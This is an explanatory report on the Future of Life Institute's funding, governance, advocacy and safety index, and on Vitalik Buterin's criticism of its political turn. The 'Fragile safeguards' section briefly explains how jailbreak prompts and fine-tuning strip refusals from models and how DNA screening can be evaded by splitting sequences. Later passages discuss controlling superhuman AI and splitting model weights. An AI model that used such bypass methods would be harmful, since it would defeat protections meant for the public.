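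The number of signatures has grown more than thirtyfold in three and a half years. People have become more worried about AI, but FLI has also become better at collecting names. Eko, one of the declaration's endorsers, runs online petitions and has a very large mailing list. Signing takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing. A million signatures may impress a senator's office, but phone calls from a thousand constituents would probably influence it more.

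The secrecy in New Orleans also drew some criticism, because people who object to a few companies deciding the future in private had started their own campaign at a private meeting. The comparison is a little unfair, since a meeting of campaigners has no power over anyone, and the declaration and its endorsers are public. Still, FLI could have published the guest list afterwards.

### Advertisements and report cards

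The declaration is part of a wider campaign with the slogan "Protect What's Human", which also includes a Pro-Human Assembly and the $8 million of advertising. The advertisements appeal to family, work and national identity, in a very different tone from the pause letter, which cited computer science papers in its footnotes. FLI says that it isn't against technology and that it believes in progress, "just not at the expense of our dignity, our communities, or our families".

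Advertising is the part of FLI's work where money matters most and results are hardest to see. An open letter by famous scientists gets free coverage, but FLI has to pay to reach television viewers in Iowa. FLI could find out whether the advertisements work by showing them in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then polling both. Without such a test, it can't tell whether a rise in concern about AI in 2026 came from the advertisements or the year's news. Buterin, whose money made the advertising possible, has objected to this kind of political campaigning.

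FLI's AI Safety Index is cheaper and aimed at a smaller audience. FLI's staff collect companies' published policies, test results and answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade. The panel considers six areas, including how a company assesses risks, the harm its current products do, and whether it has a plan for controlling AI more capable than people.

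In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C, and Meta got an F. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

The index gives journalists a simple comparison and gives companies a small reason to publish more. It measures companies' documents and commitments better than their safety, since outsiders can't inspect most of what happens inside a lab. FLI chooses the questions and the panel, and one member of the first panel, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which FLI funded that year. But the grades are consistent with what the companies themselves admit, as none of them claims to know how to control a superintelligent system.

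### The statement against Anthropic

FLI's leaders criticised Anthropic despite its top marks. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

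FLI's chair, Tegmark, signed, as did its current president and chief executive, Aguirre, and its head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek. Stephen Casper, one of the first Buterin fellows, also signed. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

FLI doesn't appear to have organized the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as the organizer. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said only that it had "joined" a coalition. But both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke for the signatories, so CAIS almost certainly ran the project.

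CAIS accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also said that in February the company had dropped promises to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson gave safety critics a general reply, saying that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In September, Anthropic had told an earlier critic that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its policy on when to slow development or strengthen protections, according to City AM's *Anthropic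 touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Those replies don't address the charge about the pause, because a company can have a policy on slowing down and still have dropped its promise to stop even if others don't. In June, Anthropic suggested a slowdown that everyone joins, which fits that reading. In 2023, FLI also wanted every important developer to join its pause, so the two sides agree on more than the statement suggests. But Anthropic thinks a careful developer should stay at the front until such an agreement exists, while FLI's leaders think that staying there keeps the race going.

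FLI's leaders could sign the statement without contradicting FLI's index, since the highest-ranked company can still get a failing grade. The statement added a broader set of accusers, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, who had written with Gebru against the ideas behind groups like FLI. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories disagree about nearly everything else, but all fear a company that mistakes its own power for the common good.

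More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the close that day.

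## Who controls the money, and why did Buterin object to its use?

FLI's directors control the money, and Buterin has no say in how they spend it. In March 2026 he complained publicly that FLI had turned from a broad plan against existential risks to political campaigning, which he thinks could backfire. He would rather fund defensive technology and stop any one company or country from dominating AI. FLI did change direction, though it did political work before his gift and has spent very little of the money on lobbying.

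### Five founders in charge

FLI's staff develop its policy positions, and the board makes sure they fit the mission. According to the institute, three of the five directors are also officers: Tegmark is chair, Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Chita-Tegmark is secretary. Tallinn and Krakovna are ordinary members.

A charity has no shareholders, and the directors of most American charities choose their own successors. FLI's board still consists entirely of its founders, so it has no outside members to question them.

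Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre can outvote FLI's other two directors. In 2022 they were also three of the four directors of the Lightcone Foundation, the separate charity that supplies nearly all of FLI's income. Unless Lightcone's board has changed since, these three people, two of them married to each other, can decide how much money FLI gets each year and how FLI uses it.

The Future of Life Institute says that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, and his public complaint about its use of the money makes that claim plausible.

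### What an unconditional gift means

Once a donor has completed a gift, the charity owns it. Before then, the donor can attach a condition, which lets them keep or reclaim the money if something doesn't happen, such as the charity raising a matching sum. The donor can also attach a restriction, which limits what the charity may spend the money on. An "unconditional" gift could therefore still be restricted. But Buterin has complained that the institute changed course, not that it broke an agreement.

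The roadmap that FLI showed Buterin might limit how it can use the money. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, a charity's written appeal for money can become part of the terms of a gift. For example, a hospital that raises money for a cancer ward can't simply spend it on a car park. But FLI's roadmap covered AI, biology, nuclear weapons, peace and public reasoning, so a campaign against dangerous AI would probably fall within it even if the roadmap were binding.

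Even donors who restrict their gifts often can't sue to enforce the restrictions. American courts have traditionally left enforcement to state attorneys general, who represent the public's interest in charities, though some states let donors sue in certain cases. An attorney general might step in if directors enriched themselves or spent money outside the charity's purposes. FLI exists to reduce risks from technology, so an attorney general would have little reason to object to its lawful advocacy about AI.

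Buterin could have protected himself with a written agreement or by giving the tokens in instalments. He expected the tokens to fetch so little that a contract may not have seemed worth the trouble. Without either safeguard, he could only try to persuade FLI, and Malwa reports that he raised his concerns with it on "several occasions" before going public.

### FLI's rules on independence

FLI refuses donations from Big Tech, any AI company and all governments. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it refuses. Buterin's gift makes these rules easy to keep. FLI has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but in 2025 its donors other than Lightcone gave a total of $36,821.

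The ban applies to donations and doesn't mention investments. At the end of 2022 Lightcone held mostly publicly traded securities, plus some stakes in private companies. A public charity doesn't have to name such holdings on its tax return. If Lightcone owned an ordinary mix of American shares, some of its later gains came from the AI boom, and FLI has partly funded its campaigning with profits from the companies it wants to restrain.

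The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires anyone making decisions for FLI to act in its best interests. The board adopted it in February 2024, after the large transfers to the affiliated charities. Its stated purpose is to protect FLI when a transaction might benefit a director or officer privately, or might give an insider more than FLI gets in return. Under tax law, the second case is an "excess benefit", and the insider owes a 25% tax on the excess.

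Such a policy works well for cases such as FLI renting an office from a director. It is less suited to a director whose investments gain or lose value depending on which laws FLI campaigns for, since that director may never do business with FLI.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn is the obvious example. He invested early in DeepMind, and in May 2021, the month FLI received its tokens, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. If Tallinn still owns even 0.1% of it, his stake is worth about $1.76 billion at that valuation, more than four times the highest estimate of what remains from Buterin's gift.

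FLI would refuse a $100 donation from Anthropic because it might seem to buy influence. Yet Tallinn, one of the five people responsible for FLI's positions, may hold a very valuable stake in the company. He has also given money to FLI.

FLI answers that Tallinn is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. It adds that "no other donor past or present" influences its positions, conceding that Tallinn does. On its finances page, FLI doesn't disclose how much he gave, whether he owns Anthropic shares, or whether he leaves the room when the board discusses the company.

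Tallinn has said he invested to take the place of investors who cared less about safety, but in 2023 he publicly doubted whether this had worked.

FLI's conduct is a better answer than its policy to the suspicion that Tallinn uses FLI to protect his investment in Anthropic, because much of what FLI does could hurt that investment. It wants a ban on superintelligence, which would wipe out much of what Anthropic's investors are paying for. It makes its research fellows give up half their pay if they go to work at Anthropic. Tegmark and Aguirre signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe the day before its shares began trading, about the worst time for a shareholder. FLI's safety index does rank Anthropic at or near the top, but with a C or C+.

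Open models are the exception, because FLI has proposed limits on them that would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. FLI has safety reasons for the proposal, and nothing shows that Tallinn's money influenced it. But an Anthropic shareholder would benefit from the limits. FLI could remove much of the suspicion by publishing its directors' holdings and the decisions they recused themselves from.

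Krakovna also has a conflict of interest that the finances page doesn't mention. She has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the fellowship penalty covers, so FLI seems to hold its students to a stricter rule than its directors.

### Buterin's complaint

Buterin posted his statement on X on 13 March 2026, a month after FLI launched its $8 million advertising campaign. He wanted people to know that his gift didn't mean he agreed with FLI's current politics.

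Buterin started with the 2021 roadmap and said that FLI had since gone through an "internal pivot", making cultural and political action its main method. He said FLI's reason was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks, is approaching fast, and that someone has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

Buterin worried mainly about political action backed by "big money pools". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes him as saying that such action can provoke a backlash and lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", without anyone intending that.

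Buterin gave biosafety as an example. He said FLI mainly wants to build guards into AI models and DNA synthesizers so that they won't produce anything dangerous. Because people can get around such guards, he argued, anyone who relies on them entirely will be tempted to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy AI company" achieve global dominance. In a passage quoted by Bitcoinist, he warned that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

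Buterin also objected to relying on regulation because governments usually exempt their national security organizations from limits on dangerous technology, and those organizations are often a source of the danger. His example was pandemic leaks from government laboratories. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that he also thought AI safety would lose credibility around the world if people associated it with one company's or country's bid for dominance.

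Buterin's post also included praise. He was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as America, Europe and China. He also liked FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power. He ended by wishing FLI well and urging it to be careful.

FLI didn't immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the post. Aguirre has responded that FLI and Buterin agree on many technical approaches.

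### Did FLI change course?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did put some of the money into political advocacy, but it had already campaigned on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and the EU's AI rules before 2021. Its director of European policy started work in May 2021, the month the tokens arrived. Anyone who looked into FLI then would have expected it to spend some of the money on advocacy.

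FLI's grants have shifted from research towards advocacy and media, its publicity spending tripled in 2025, and much of its newer advocacy is about AI alone. But FLI kept some of the broader plan going, including its nuclear projects, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons and support for Improve the News.

Some coverage of the dispute exaggerated the sums. Malwa wrote that FLI was "now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars". FLI's tax returns for 2021 to 2024 show about $1.2 million in lobbying spending, roughly 0.25% of what the tokens sold for. Advertising costs more, but FLI spent $5.8 million on all its marketing and communications in 2025.

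### Could the campaign backfire?

There is no clear sign that it has. Congress has not passed the ban on state AI laws that FLI and many others opposed. The EU has kept the duties on AI developers that FLI asked for. The declaration has supporters on the left and right, which makes it harder for either party to attack FLI as a tool of the other.

Buterin's worry is more plausible as a forecast. FLI justified its advertising campaign by pointing to the industry's election spending. The industry can use FLI's spending to justify its own, and it has far more money.

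The word "authoritarian" describes some of FLI's proposals better than its methods. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments would have to know where the world's large stocks of AI chips are and what people are doing with them. Inspectors with that much access could also spy on companies or favour some over others. FLI wants the public to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, which would limit what officials could decide alone, but it has said much less about who would oversee the inspectors.

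FLI also told the Trump administration in 2025 that uncontrollable AI would threaten the president's authority. The argument was shrewd given the audience, but awkward for a group that campaigns against concentrated power.

### Fragile safeguards

Buterin is right that people can bypass the safeguards in AI models. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but a "jailbreak" is a prompt worded so that the model answers anyway. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also fine-tune it, or train it a little more, which can remove the refusals altogether. DNA-making machines have a similar weakness. Software can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but a skilled user might alter the machine or split a sequence into harmless-looking pieces.

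This is a weaker argument against FLI than Buterin suggests, because FLI's main demands don't depend on refusals. Under licensing, a regulator would test a model before release, and under the ban on superintelligence, nobody would build the system. If developers can't make a dangerous model reliably refuse harmful requests, they have a reason not to build it.

It is also a reason not to publish it, and Buterin's fear of a ban on open-source AI has some basis in the limits FLI has proposed. The next step he describes, in which safety advocates help one trusted company dominate, doesn't fit FLI. It spent up to $4 million on research into how AI could concentrate power, and its leaders have publicly attacked the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

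### Who would regulate the generals?

Buterin's point about national security is probably his strongest. The EU's AI Act, FLI's biggest legislative success, doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Biological weapons provide a precedent. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning them, which came into force in 1975, but kept its weapons programme anyway. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

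In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broad access to its models. Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Buterin sided with the company and told its chief executive that he would think significantly more highly of Anthropic if it didn't back down, DL News reported. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*.

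FLI has taken military AI more seriously than this criticism implies. It has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and its statement on superintelligence makes no exception for armies. But governments would write the law, and they would be tempted to exempt themselves. A ban that stopped OpenAI but not a military laboratory might make the outcome worse, because the work would continue in secret.

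### FLI's case for politics

Buterin (2026) acknowledged that AI is advancing quickly in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay published on 28 November, noting that the world had gone from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. FLI could reasonably have decided that a plan from 2021 was out of date, since research that takes ten years to produce results is much less attractive to someone who expects superintelligence within two.

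FLI is also right that the companies spend far more than it does on lobbying. But in 2024 it could have more than doubled its lobbying spending without exceeding its legal limit. FLI spends much more on persuading the public than on lobbying, so the aim of countering the companies' lobbyists explains why it entered politics better than it explains how it spends its money.

Aguirre's claim about technical agreement is fairly accurate. FLI has helped fund devices that could check how people use AI chips, and Buterin is paying for secure hardware. Both require many of the same techniques, such as making a chip hard to tamper with and verifying what software it is running. But Buterin mostly wants hardware that protects its owner from outsiders, while FLI is interested in hardware that lets outsiders hold its owner to a rule.

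Buterin has considered an idea close to FLI's own. In a January 2025 essay, he discussed a "soft pause" for a moment of extreme danger, in which the world would cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. He preferred to try legal liability first.

### Defence instead of control

Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. He explained it in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that technology had made the world much better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. He thanked Tallinn, among others, for comments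 on the draft.

Buterin wants to speed up inventions that make attacks harder and give them to everyone. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure hardware among his priorities. He recently committed about $40 million to such work, with a large share for hardware. The total is a little less than FLI spent in 2025.

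Air filters show the appeal of Buterin's approach. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 2.5 others, almost always indoors. If better filtration prevents 60% of those infections, each person infects only one other and the outbreak stops growing. The filters work whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or a government laboratory, and nobody has to obey a rule or trust an inspector. The approach therefore avoids the national security problem that he sees in regulation.

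The defensive strategy is much weaker against AI itself. Secure computers would make it harder for an AI system to break into a power grid, but nobody knows what would protect people from a system that is better than they are at persuasion, planning and research. Defences also take years to install, and AI advances that help defenders can also help attackers. FLI's pause or ban could give people time to build the defences, so the two strategies are more compatible than the dispute makes them seem.

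### The race to be the good guys

In his November essay, Buterin argued against a plan that many people at the leading AI laboratories find attractive. He was responding to Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since his teens. Alexander had criticised "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees who think their company is building something catastrophic should quit and warn the world.

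Alexander wanted to keep open what he called plan C, in which companies that care about safety race ahead to build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful competitors catch up.

Buterin objected that any laboratory can convince itself that it is the careful one. If several follow the plan, each will see the others as a threat, and they will end up in an arms race while all saying they are protecting the public. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that he doubted the technical assumptions, such as that the leader could keep control of its system under so much pressure. He also thought the companies' plans for sharing the wealth were mostly for their own countries' citizens.

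He turned one of Alexander's ideas against the plan. Alexander had once distinguished weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence and rhetoric, from reasoned argument, which favours whoever is right. Racing and advertising both work equally well for everyone. This helps to explain why Buterin dislikes FLI's advertising campaigns even when he shares their aims, since AI companies can also buy television time in Iowa, and can afford more of it than FLI.

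Buterin and FLI agree about plan C. FLI's leaders had signed the statement against Anthropic ten days before his essay. But he and FLI disagree about open models. Buterin sympathizes with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models, because this makes other countries less dependent on a few American companies. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also sees open models as a way to spread defensive tools. FLI worries that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Buterin claimed only "medium confidence" in his views.

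He also suggested a compromise for very powerful systems, a "transparent sandbox". Anyone who has all of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. Buterin would physically split the weights among several countries so that no single organization had the complete set. This would prevent the secret national project that he fears regulation would lead to, as long as nobody kept a copy.

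But a company would have to hand over its most valuable property, which no company is likely to do voluntarily, and rival governments would have to agree on where the pieces go and who may use them. Someone would have to persuade legislators in several countries to require the handover, which is the kind of political work Buterin criticised FLI for doing.
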